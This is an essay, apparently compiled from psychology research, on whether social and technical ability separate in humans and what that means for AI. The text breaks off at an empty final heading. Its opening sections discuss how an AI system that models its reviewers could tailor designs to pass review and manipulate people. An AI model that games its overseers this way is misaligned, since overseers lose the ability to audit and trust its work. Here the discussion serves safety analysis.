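# General ability and the separation of social from technical skill: the human evidence and what it says about machines

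## The question, and what tests of ability measure

Technical ability is skill at reasoning about things and abstractions, as in mathematics, spatial problems, mechanisms and engineering. Social ability is skill at working out what people think, feel and will do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others of every kind, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Yet some people are strong with machines and weak with people, and brain damage can harm one ability and spare the other. These facts about humans bear on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could design a bridge or a chip as well as the best engineers and still be poor at predicting or manipulating people.

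A narrow program can plainly have technical skill without social skill. A chess engine beats every grandmaster without any information about its opponent. Whether the two skills can be separated is a difficult question only for a system broad enough to do an engineer's whole job, which includes interpreting a vague brief, guessing what the client forgot to mention and persuading a review board.

### Why anyone would want such a machine

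The AI safety paper *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) called for more work on systems that don't use human models. A human model, in their sense, is whatever a system has learned about people's preferences or thinking from what people say, do and approve of. Most practical proposals for safe AI at the time relied on such a model to find out what people want.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a very capable AI system that has to design a new city's mass transit. Its operators are fairly sure, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the city should build the design depends on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably looks good because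 it is good, but if it does, the design may look good partly because of what the system has learned about its judges.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that half of all candidate designs are sound, and that reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and, by honest mistake, 10% of the unsound ones. Then 90% of approved designs are sound. If the system uses information about what reviewers look for to get 80% of its unsound designs past them, that share falls to 53%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant say the review is no longer an independent audit, because the thing under review already contains information about the reviewers. They compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers instead of the material, so that the student's marks reveal less about what the student knows.

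Some of the problem remains even if the system is ignorant of people. Engineers who see a flawed design will reject it, adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds this process favours designs whose flaws the engineers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search for a design. They also worry about bugs. If a programming error reversed the sign of a system's goal, they would rather the goal had been about solving puzzles than about what humans care about.

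They acknowledge several difficulties. A machine that proves theorems or builds things atom by atom does not by itself make the future go well, and somebody has to turn human wishes into tasks that make no mention of humans. Written objectives tend to omit things people care about, and the usual remedy, letting the machine work out what its users meant, requires a model of the users. Imitating human thought may also turn out to be the best route to high performance, in which case the machine could acquire human preferences too. Tasks also reveal something about people, since a transit system is for passengers and even an abstract puzzle carries some trace of whoever set it.

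This leakage is a matter of degree. A chip's specification contains little about people, a bridge's somewhat more, and a transit system's a great deal. Training material also matters. Large language models are trained on human text, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system raised in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

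All of this assumes that top-level engineering skill can exist without skill at reading people. So far, researchers have measured both skills extensively only in humans, and most of the evidence on how they relate consists of correlations between test scores.

### Correlations in plain words

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of scores from their average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

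A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Hrabač and Trkulja (2020), in *Of cheese and bedsheets*, work through a case with three students, who studied for 3, 8 and 14 days and scored 76, 77 and 97 points in an exam. The averages are 8.33 days and 83.33 points, the standard deviations 5.51 and 11.84. For each student, take the distance from the average in days, multiply it by the distance from the average in points, and add up the three results, which gives 118.67. Then divide by the two standard deviations and by the number of students less one:

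r = 118.67 / (2 × 5.51 × 11.84) = 0.91

If we add a fourth student who studied for one day and scored 100, r drops to 0.12. One person can change a correlation this much when the sample is small, so evidence from a handful of unusual people needs caution. A correlation also doesn't show its cause. Two abilities may go together because one helps develop the other, or because good schooling or good health improves both.

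Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, collected correlations from ordinary life for comparison. Taking a drug like ibuprofen correlates with feeling less pain at 0.14, being a man with weighing more at 0.26, and height with weight among American adults at 0.44. They call 0.30 "large" for psychology, but it is "weak" on the scale that Hrabač and Trkulja quote. As Funder and Ozer insist, such labels are not much use without a comparison.

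If half the population passes each of two pass-or-fail tests, and the results correlate at 0.30, then 65 of every 100 people who pass one test also pass the other. If the tests instead give graded scores that follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people who are above average on one are also above average on the other. So even with a correlation that psychologists would call large, many people are above average with things and below average with people.

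When all the tests in a large battery correlate positively, statisticians can extract a single dimension, called g or the general factor, that captures what the tests share.

### What people do in the tests

Many experts regard Raven's Progressive Matrices as the best single measure of g. It measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that do not depend on learned knowledge. A typical item is a three-by-three grid of abstract figures with the bottom-right cell empty, and the person picks the missing figure from eight options. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes how people usually solve an item. They scan the grid for recurring elements, compare neighbouring cells, guess at a rule, check it against the other rows and columns, and apply it to the empty cell. Suppose each row contains a triangle,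 a circle and a square in some order, while the number of dots grows from left to right. A person who notices only the shapes can rule out some options but has to guess among the rest.

Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025), in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, list five kinds of rule that earlier researchers had derived from solvers' spoken reports, eye movements and errors. A feature may stay constant along a row, or grow or shrink in steps. One figure may be added to another or subtracted from it. Three values may be distributed among the three cells, or two values may be distributed with the third cell left without one. This last pattern is the hardest to spot. An item's difficulty depends on the kind of rule and increases with the number of rules, because the solver has to keep track of them all. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges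 from Representing Relations* reports that accuracy on the advanced version falls from 90% to 10% across the items.

Even the benchmark, Raven's advanced test, agrees only partly with other ability tests. Lozano and colleagues report that it correlates at 0.78 with a second matrix test built on the same kinds of rule, and at 0.48 with a broad battery of ability tests. We shouldn't expect a test about people to correlate more strongly with Raven's than another matrix test does.

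Tests of social ability mostly aim to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example: a friend remarks that the room is a bit hot, and the person next to the closed window understands that she would like it open.

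The classic test is the false-belief task. *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019), a review of social tests used with patients, describes the version with two puppets. Sally puts a ball in one of two places and leaves, and Anne moves it to the other. When Sally comes back, the child is asked where she will look. The right answer is the first place, and to give it the child has to set aside knowledge that Sally lacks. Children can usually give the right answer aloud from about the age of four, though some studies of eye movements suggest that they look towards the correct place from about three. Healthy adults hardly ever fail, so the task is of little use for ranking them.

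Research on adults often uses two harder tests. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, a person sees 36 photographs showing only the area around someone's eyes, and for each picks one of four words, such as bored, arrogant, flustered or preoccupied. The correct answers were set by agreement. According to *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?*, the developers tried the words out on eight judges and kept an item when at least five chose the same word and no more than two chose any one of the wrong ones. A large population study then settled the final set. A high score therefore means seeing faces as other people see them, and nobody checks it against what the person in the photograph felt. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found that scores on a short form of the test correlated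 strongly with vocabulary and only moderately with skill at perceiving emotions. Word knowledge may therefore partly explain any correlation between Eyes Test scores and general ability.

The Faux Pas Test consists of short stories, some of which have a character who unintentionally says something hurtful or awkward. In one that Strachan and colleagues reproduce, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The person taking the test has to say whether anyone said something they should not have said, and what it was, and then answer a question to check that they followed the story. The last question, which is the important one, is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. To see that she did not, and also that Jill is hurt, the person has to work out what two people are thinking and feeling at once.

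The adult version that Eddy describes has ten stories with a blunder and ten without, and the ones without identify people who find offence everywhere. But only the stories with a blunder include the question about what the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no, so someone who habitually answers no would get full marks on that question. A person might also pass by knowing the rules of polite conversation, without thinking much about anyone's mind.

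Eddy also raises the broader problem that nearly all the popular tests prompt people, explicitly or implicitly, to think about what someone has in mind, so they can fail to identify people who can do this when asked but seldom do it in daily life. Of the twelve most popular measures she reviews, only one probably shows whether people attribute thoughts unprompted. In that test, people watch two animated triangles move about and describe what they see.

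Studies of patients offer another kind of evidence. Neuropsychologists speak of a dissociation when an illness or injury impairs one ability and spares another. Eddy's review describes a cartoon test in which people judge either what a character named Yoni is thinking of or what he is close to. Some groups of patients with Parkinson's disease or schizophrenia did badly on the questions about his thoughts but normally on those about his position. The cause may be damage to a specifically social ability, or it may be that questions about thoughts are harder and a weakened brain fails at hard things first. Researchers therefore prize a double dissociation, in which a second case shows the opposite pattern.

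### Reading people, influencing them, and wanting to

These tests measure reading, which means working out what someone believes, feels or will do. They don't require anyone to change another person's mind. Influence is a separate achievement. It means changing what people believe or do, honestly or not, and manipulation is the dishonest or covert kind. Wanting to influence people is a matter of goals, which neither the Eyes Test nor the Faux Pas Test measures.

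People often confuse the three, perhaps because they so often occur together in one person, such as a good salesman. But one can occur without the others. A novelist may understand people very well and be hopeless at persuading a publisher to pay a larger advance. A website that shows visitors a thousand headlines and keeps whichever gets the most clicks influences people without representing any of their beliefs. Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers, who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass review, could end up with designs that fool them even though the system neither models them nor wants anything from them.

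Kumar and Garrabrant write that a system with accurate models of humans "is close to" one that uses those models to manipulate them, because a good psychological model makes it easier to find people's mistakes and the loopholes they overlook. That is plausible, but they don't measure how close, and a machine could in principle understand people without having the skill or the motive to manipulate them. A machine that reads people badly might also make up for it with many attempts. For the engineering machine, then, there are three things to find out: whether it would read people well, whether it would be skilled at manipulating them, and whether it would have a motive to do so. The human test scores bear most directly on the first.

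Researchers can interpret the human evidence in three ways. Some hold that understanding people is general ability applied to people, so a machine capable of the best engineering would also learn to predict people, given enough material about them. Others hold that it is a separate faculty, which a machine could lack even if its other abilities were intact. Still others think that differences among humans are a poor guide to machines either way, because all humans have the same general kind of brain and grow up among other people, and neither need be true of a machine.

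## The case that understanding people is general ability applied to people

The view that understanding people is general ability applied to people goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Around 1900, psychologists were measuring how fast people press a button or how small a difference in pitch they can hear, and critics complained that such trivial measurements revealed nothing important about the mind. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, used correlations to test whether these measurements were related to intelligence in ordinary life.

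At a preparatory school he collected the boys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics and a ranking of their musical ability, and he tested how finely they could tell musical notes apart. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between musical ability and telling notes apart, although most writers of the time thought those two were closely connected. Musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling notes apart. Mathematics, which many people then regarded as an entirely independent faculty, correlated with the other measures at between 0.45 and 0.70. Since mathematics and music were both related to all the other measures despite their reputation as separate talents, a believer in general ability can expect the same of social talent.

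Spearman concluded that different kinds of mental activity correlate because all of them are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He regarded any test, whatever its subject, as another estimate of "the one great common Intellective Function".

He also argued that measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. He devised a correction and checked it with a shooting experiment, in which a man and a woman each fired several rounds at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives almost exactly 1, as expected, since both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the correction to data on schoolchildren, the correlation with general intelligence was 0.99 for classics, 0.86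 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.98 for common sense outside school.

Spearman's figure for common sense is his closest result to one about social ability, but it isn't very close, because a child can also have common sense about things other than people, such as money. His samples were also small, with one of his main correlations coming from only 22 boys. His correction sometimes produced impossible correlations, such as 1.04.

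The positive manifold has held up well. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, report on 62 tests, of which each participant took a random few. Of the 1,891 pairs of tests, 98% correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.41. Even the test most weakly related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

### The one-factor model

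In modern notation, Spearman's idea is that a person's score on any test has two parts:

zᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here zᵢ is the person's score on test i, and g is the person's general ability, both in standard deviations above or below the average. The loading λᵢ is a fixed number for each test that measures how heavily the test depends on g. The specific part sᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this test requires. In this model, the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another.

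For scores in this form, the correlation between two tests is the average, over everyone who took them, of one score multiplied by the other. Multiplying out gives

zᵢzⱼ = λᵢλⱼg² + λᵢgsⱼ + λⱼgsᵢ + sᵢsⱼ

The average of g² is 1, because g has a standard deviation of 1. The other three terms average out to zero, because they multiply things that are unrelated. What remains is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The table works this out for four tests with invented loadings.

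| Test | Loading on g | Matrices | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Faux Pas Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.9 | – | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.72 | – | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mental rotation | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – | 0.30 |
| Faux Pas Test | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

Nobody can observe g directly, but we can calculate each test's loading on it from the correlations between the tests. The square of the loading for matrices is its correlation with vocabulary (0.72) times its correlation with mental rotation (0.54), divided by the correlation between vocabulary and mental rotation (0.48). That gives 0.81, so the loading is 0.9.

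The model also makes the testable prediction that matrices will correlate more strongly than vocabulary with every other test, and always by the same ratio. In the table, 0.54/0.48 and 0.45/0.40 both equal 1.125. In Spearman's school, the ratio of the correlation for classics to the correlation for French was 1.16 with English, 1.04 with mathematics, 1.02 with pitch and 1.11 with music. These ratios are close for a small group of boys.

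In this model, a test of social ability is like any other test. The Faux Pas Test in the table correlates with mental rotation because both depend on g. But the model leaves a lot of room for exceptions. The share of the differences in scores that g accounts for is the square of the loading, which is 25% for the Faux Pas Test. People three standard deviations above the mean in g would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on it, and if scores follow a bell curve, about one in 24 of them would score below the mean. Spearman mentions as an exception that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, and points out that a correlation is only a tendency.

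### Broad abilities between g and the tests

Suppose a second social test also has a g loading of 0.5. If the two social tests share only g, they should correlate at 0.25. If they actually correlated at 0.50, they would have to share something else as well, and a separate social faculty would be a good candidate.

Spearman found a case like this in his own data when he compared two Latin exercises, translation and grammar, with two French ones, prose and dictation. What the Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86 with what the French ones had in common, but a pure one-factor model would give a correlation of 1. He estimated that about a quarter of what each pair shared was unrelated to the other pair.

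Later psychologists found many such clusters, and in 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll arranged them in a hierarchy. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, describe the version now in use, which has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as verbal ability, visuospatial processing and quantitative knowledge below it, and narrower skills and the tests themselves at the bottom. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement on a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence at the top.

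The arithmetic is the same as before, but the path between two tests can now be longer. Suppose mental rotation and paper folding each load 0.8 on spatial ability, vocabulary loads 0.8 on verbal ability, and spatial and verbal ability each load 0.8 on g. The two spatial tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Paper folding and vocabulary share only g, so the path between them has four steps and they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

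In a hierarchy of this kind, social tests can form a cluster and understanding people can still be general ability applied to people, as long as the cluster depends on g about as heavily as verbal or spatial ability does.

Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined the results of 60 articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* and found that broad abilities correlate with one another at between 0.52 and 0.66 on average, depending on the statistical model. If all of them loaded equally on g, each loading would be the square root of that correlation, or between 0.72 and 0.81. g would then account for 52% to 66% of the differences between people in each broad ability. That is a large share for a single dimension, but a third to a half of the differences would still be due to something else.

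These correlations are higher than those between raw test scores because Bryan and Mayer used estimates that allow for unreliable measurement, as they explain in their *Technical Supplement*. The average also has little to do with social ability, since only about five of the 103 candidate studies in the supplement used a test of emotional intelligence. Most of the others used standard intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales, so the average mainly describes how closely verbal, spatial, quantitative and similar abilities go together. Bryan and Mayer suggest using it to judge newly proposed intelligences. When they later compared people-centred abilities with thing-centred ones, they found the two groups distinct.

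### Social intelligence from Thorndike to Wechsler

The idea of a separate social intelligence is almost as old as g. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed it in a magazine article, *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), which distinguished three kinds of intelligence. Mechanical intelligence deals with things such as guns, boats and rivers, and abstract intelligence with ideas and symbols. Social intelligence is "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". This definition covers influence as well as social ability.

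Thorndike's main example is the best mechanic in a factory, who may fail as a foreman because he lacks social intelligence. Thorndike thought that people were fairly consistent within each kind of intelligence, so that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. But he had no test results for social intelligence, and he accepted that someone notably intelligent in one respect is usually above average in others. Spearman could therefore have agreed with most of the article, though the two men differed on how much the exceptions mattered.

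Thorndike also foresaw that social intelligence would be hard to test in a laboratory, though it is easy to see in a nursery or a barracks. He wrote that it needs people to respond to and time to adapt, and that it works through face, voice and gesture. An examiner could show a child photographs of women and ask which one is worried, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could replace real people.

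Psychologists went ahead with paper tests anyway. The best known was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from 1926. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, describe a later short version with five parts, in which people choose a solution to a social problem, recognise faces they have seen, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour, pick the state of mind behind a remark, and select the best ending to a joke. Its developers said it measured the ability to get along with others. But scores correlated with verbal intelligence at up to 0.70, and Weis and Süß found no evidence that the scores agreed with other measures of social intelligence. A correlation of 0.70 is almost as high as the one between Raven's advanced test and a second matrix test.

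In *History, Her Story*, the industrial psychologist Frank Landy reviews this history and calls most of the research between 1920 and the early 1960s a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with an ill-conceived test. By 1960, he writes, most serious experts on mental testing had dismissed social intelligence. They included Lee Cronbach, David Wechsler, Anne Anastasi and Robert L. Thorndike, Edward Thorndike's son. The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan recalls that Cronbach's critiques had by then more or less ended research on how people perceive one another.

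That verdict applied to the tests that existed at the time. In the 1960s O'Sullivan and her colleagues built 23 new tests from photographs, sounds and cartoons. By her account, Cronbach accepted in 1970 that they had found at least one clearly unique factor.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social*, Wechsler, who created the most widely used intelligence scales, held the stronger view that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to social situations. In Picture Arrangement, one of the subtests in his scales, a person puts shuffled drawings, often of people in everyday situations, in an order that tells a story. This involves working out what the characters want and will do next, yet Bryan and Mayer's supplement describes it as a test of reasoning.

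Some later studies fit Wechsler's view. Weis and Süß describe a 1978 study by Keating that compared three written tests of social intelligence with three academic tests. The social tests correlated with one another no more strongly than with the academic tests, and they were no better at predicting how well people got on socially, as rated by their peers. In 1991 Riggio and colleagues found that a mostly pictorial social battery from O'Sullivan's research group loaded on the same factor as Wechsler's vocabulary test.

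Weis and Süß suspect that the format explains part of this. Good readers have an advantage on any written multiple-choice test, including one about people. Tests that used photographs or live interviews sometimes, but not always, produced a separate social factor. The possible effect of format is a serious weakness in the historical case for Wechsler's view. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Power of Two* says that Thorndike's idea declined because nobody could prove that social intelligence was more than IQ applied to relationships. But that lack of proof doesn't show that Wechsler was right, especially if the tests were poor.

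### From people to machines

Applied to machines, the view leads to an argument with four steps.

1. People succeed at very different kinds of problem largely because of one general ability. They notice regularities, keep several relations in mind, guess at what lies behind them and check the guess.
2. People are one more complex system. Their behaviour depends on beliefs, wishes and habits that an observer can't see but can infer.
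3. A machine that matches the best engineers must have a great deal of this general ability, because engineering keeps presenting new problems.
4. Such a machine could therefore work people out, if it had enough information about them.

The Faux Pas Test shows why this view is attractive. In the story about the curtains, the best explanation of Lisa's remark is that she doesn't know they are new. An engineer who sees the pressure fall on one side of a pump infers that a valve is blocked. In both cases somebody explains what they can see by something they can't see, and uses the explanation to predict what will happen next. The argument doesn't require the machine to have feelings or to find people interesting. The machine might also lack quick social intuition and reach the same answers by slow reasoning, as some autistic people may do.

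If the argument is right, an engineering machine that knows nothing about people has the ability to learn about them and lacks only the information. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designer would judge its reviewers poorly only as long as its makers kept information about people from it.

The factor model shows only that one dimension summarises the correlations well. It doesn't show that a single ability *causes* the scores, as the first step claims. A stock market index also summarises how share prices rise and fall together, but it doesn't move the prices, which may move together because of interest rates, a war or many causes at once. The table of four tests would look the same whether g were one mechanism in the brain or a large collection of overlapping ones. Spearman allowed for a "group of Functions" and deliberately left the nature of the common function out of his paper.

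This gap matters much more for machines than for people. A school can predict which pupils will do well without knowing why the scores go together, because next year's pupils will be much like this year's. But a machine may have acquired its engineering skill in a very different way from a person. To conclude that it could also learn to understand people, we would need to know that the processes behind its engineering also work on people.

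The second step also needs evidence other than correlations between scores, which can't show that predicting a person is like predicting a pump or a power grid. Someone who answers the question about Lisa correctly may have reasoned it out as an engineer would or imagined being Lisa, and would get the same score either way.

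## The case that understanding people is a separate faculty

Other researchers think that people use a mental system specialised for understanding minds to answer questions like the one about Lisa. On this view, the human mind has several specialised systems, including one for physical objects, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another.

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the American psychologist Howard Gardner proposed several intelligences in place of a single general one, including logical-mathematical, spatial and interpersonal intelligence. He described interpersonal intelligence as skill at noticing other people's moods and intentions and, like Thorndike's social intelligence, it included using what one notices to influence them. Gardner relied more on brain damage, prodigies and evolutionary history than on test correlations. He thought most tests draw on the same verbal and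 logical skills whatever they are supposed to measure. Weis and Süß suspected the same of the early social tests.

Gardner's intelligences are broad talents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described something narrower in *The Modularity of Mind*, also from 1983. Fodor's modules each deal with one kind of input and work fast and automatically. The rest of the mind receives a module's simple result but not the steps that produced it. Each module has its own place in the brain, develops in a set order and breaks down in characteristic ways. Most important, a module is "encapsulated", meaning it can't use information from the rest of the mind. For example, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

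Fodor's idea of a module was meant for perception and language, and he thought general reasoning was not modular. Much of social ability looks more like general reasoning. To work out what Lisa knew, a person may use anything they know about curtains, friendship or Lisa's usual tact, so social ability as a whole can hardly be a module in Fodor's sense.

The psychologist Alan Leslie therefore proposed a smaller innate mechanism. A toddler can pretend that a banana is a telephone without becoming confused about bananas, so the child must have some way of keeping what a person pretends separate from what is true. Leslie argued that the same mechanism later represents what other people believe, and he proposed a similar one for understanding how physical objects behave. He attributed three-year-olds' failures on the false-belief task to a more general difficulty in setting aside what they themselves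 know. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen added mechanisms for detecting goals and the direction of someone's gaze, and argued that autism can impair people's understanding of minds without impairing their understanding of objects.

Leslie's account also explains why social tests correlate with all the others. A written test of social ability requires vocabulary, memory and self-control as well as the special mechanism, so scores would go up and down with general ability even if the mechanism were unrelated to it. This makes it harder to use correlations as evidence for or against the view.

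### Objects and minds

Psychologists call the everyday ability to predict how objects will behave intuitive physics, and the ability to predict how people will behave intuitive psychology. The two use different information. Intuitive physics uses shapes, speeds and signs of weight to predict what will fall, roll or break, while intuitive psychology uses words, faces, gaze and movement to infer beliefs and wishes that nobody can see. When a man walks into a glass door, an onlooker uses intuitive physics to predict the bump and intuitive psychology to infer that the man didn't know the door was there.

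The abilities to understand objects and people both appear early. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (Liu, Lydic and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which infants under a year old look longer at a ball that hovers in mid-air than at one that behaves normally, and look longer when a character takes a needlessly long route to its goal. Some psychologists conclude that infants have separate systems of "core knowledge" for objects and for agents. Others think the surprising scenes merely look more novel. The two sets of expectations also overlap, since infants expect people, like objects, to be solid.

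Infants' knowledge of physical support develops in a regular order. They first expect an object to stay up if it touches another object, later only if it is on top of the other object, and finally only if its centre is over the support. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues, 2023) treats this order as a sign of an innate system, though a child who learned entirely from experience might also master the simplest rule first.

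In adults, thinking about people activates areas that include the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain on each side, and the nearby superior temporal sulcus. Judging weight and stability activates a different set, mostly in the parietal and frontal lobes. But activity during a social task does not show that an area is used only for social tasks. Carter and Huettel (2013) describe a continuing dispute about whether the temporoparietal junction is specifically social. In *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex* (Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues, 2009), judging social compatibility and judging physical distance activated a common parietal area.

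### Is there one ability behind intuitive physics?

People might predict how a tower of blocks will fall by using general skills such as picturing shapes and keeping them in mind. In *When it all falls down* (Mitko and Fischer, 2020), 100 people watched videos of unstable towers and judged which side most of the blocks would land on. Their scores correlated at 0.29 with a paper-folding test and 0.26 with a mental rotation test. The correlations with two tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, were close to zero.

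Mitko and Fischer then removed from the tower scores everything that the spatial and memory tests could predict, and checked whether people still differed reliably. Scores on one half of the towers had correlated at 0.50 with scores on the other half. Afterwards the correlation was 0.46, so most of the consistent differences between people had some other source.

To test whether that source was specific to towers, Mitko and colleagues gave 71 people five different tasks. Besides the towers, participants judged whether a hidden disc had reappeared in the right place, which of two colliding bowling balls was heavier, which of two canisters was heavier from watching someone lift them, and whether a ball rolling down a ramp would knock an object off a platform. All ten correlations between the tasks were positive, ranging from about 0.22 to 0.54. When the researchers tested a single factor on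 answers they had not used to calculate it, it accounted for 21% to 47% of the differences between people on each task. For every task except the bowling balls, the factor predicted people's answers about as well as their other answers on the same task did.

In a second experiment, with 80 people, a short version of the five tasks correlated at about 0.37 with mental rotation and slightly negatively with spatial working memory. Most of the consistent differences between people remained after allowing for both. In a third experiment, with 219 people, the short version correlated at about 0.34 with a new task in which people judged from photographs whether an object would stay put on a slope. The correlation fell to about 0.25 after allowing for mental rotation and memory for faces.

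Mitko and colleagues conclude that people have a dedicated resource for intuitive physics. Because working memory correlates closely with fluid intelligence, they also think fluid intelligence is unlikely to be what the five tasks share. Their second experiment supports this only weakly, because they dropped 122 of the 249 people who completed it for poor performance on the memory task. Leaving out low scorers narrows the range of scores, which usually weakens correlations. The earlier study lost far fewer people and also found no link with working memory, but it used only the towers, which may not require much memory.

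More importantly, none of these experiments tested reasoning about people. Recognising faces is different from working out what someone believes. Someone who believes in general ability could also accept the physics factor as one more broad ability below g, like verbal or spatial ability. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to give the same people the physics tasks, good social tests and a full battery of general ability tests.

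### Physical and social reasoning in the scanner

Liu and colleagues compared the two domains by showing 49 adults short films based on the infant experiments while a scanner measured blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In the physical films, a solid object might pass through another. In the psychological films, a character might suddenly pursue a different goal or take a pointless detour.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 17 people and then with 32. Both times, an area called the left supramarginal gyrus was more active for surprising physical events than for expected ones, but showed no such difference for psychological events. Areas linked to deliberate attention were more active for surprises of both kinds. The superior temporal sulcus was more active for films about characters than for films about objects, but it did not consistently distinguish surprising actions from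 expected ones. So the researchers found a specialised response to physical surprises but no matching response to psychological ones. They suggest that the surprising actions may have been too easy to explain away, because people do change their minds.

A few films, such as one in which a character walked through a solid wall, required both physical and social understanding. Across all the runs, these films produced extra activity in both the physics areas and one of the social areas. Much of everyday understanding also requires both. For example, to see that a detour is pointless, the viewer has to know that no obstacle was in the way. Specialised systems would therefore have to exchange information constantly, which is hard to reconcile with Fodor's strict encapsulation.

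Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012) found a stronger contrast in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*. They scanned 45 students while they read or watched short items and answered a question about each. In one social story, a girl takes forbidden sweets, feels guilty and puts them back, and the question was whether her mother knew. In a mechanical puzzle, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and brakes at once, and the question was whether the flare would land in front of the snowmobile.

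The social items raised activity in one brain network above its resting level and lowered activity in another below its resting level. The mechanical items did the reverse. The pattern held for both texts and videos. Using data from 396 other people, Jack and colleagues confirmed that it closely matched areas whose activity moves in opposite directions when people rest in a scanner.

Difficulty alone can't explain why one task raises activity above rest and the other lowers it, because resting is easier than either task. The students answered 82% of the social questions correctly and only 68% of the mechanical ones, but the contrast remained when the researchers compared the easier half of the mechanical items with the harder half of the social ones. *On the relationship between the "default mode network" and the "social brain"* mentions doubts about the resting-state opposition, which can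 partly result from how researchers process the scans. Jack and colleagues repeated their analysis without the most disputed step and still found the opposition, though over a smaller area.

These results suggest that people find it hard to think in both ways at the same moment, but they don't show that someone who is good at one is bad at the other. Two tasks can be hard to do at once even if being good at one doesn't make a person worse at the other. People can also switch between the two ways of thinking, so an engineer can think about a pump in the morning and a client in the afternoon.

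### The logic of double dissociation

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Brain damage can give better evidence of this dependence, if researchers interpret that evidence carefully.

A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder than the other. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with an injured knee who can walk but not run, although both depend on the same knee.

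The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued in 1955 that researchers should look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice analysed the reasoning in detail in 1988. Suppose patient A scores 90% on mechanical questions and 30% on social ones, while patient B scores 30% and 90%. If both kinds of question depended on a single capacity, and more of it always helped, B's higher social score would mean that B had more of it left than A, while A's higher mechanical score would mean the reverse. Both can't be true, so the patients must differ in at least two ways.

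The argument requires each patient to outscore the other on one task. It is not enough for the two patients to have different best tasks. Suppose patient C scores 90% on mechanical questions and 70% on social ones, while patient D scores 20% and 40%. C does better on the mechanical questions than on the social ones, and D does the reverse, but C outscores D on both. D may have lost more of a single capacity, if mechanical performance falls faster than social performance as that capacity shrinks. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*.

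Even a genuine double dissociation shows only that the patients differ in two ways. Neuropsychologists often went further and inferred two modules, one for each task. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the view of the mind behind this inference, in which discrete components, each with its own function, are joined by pathways. If damage can disable one component and spare the rest, a double dissociation seems to reveal the boundary between two components.

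### Plaut's simulation

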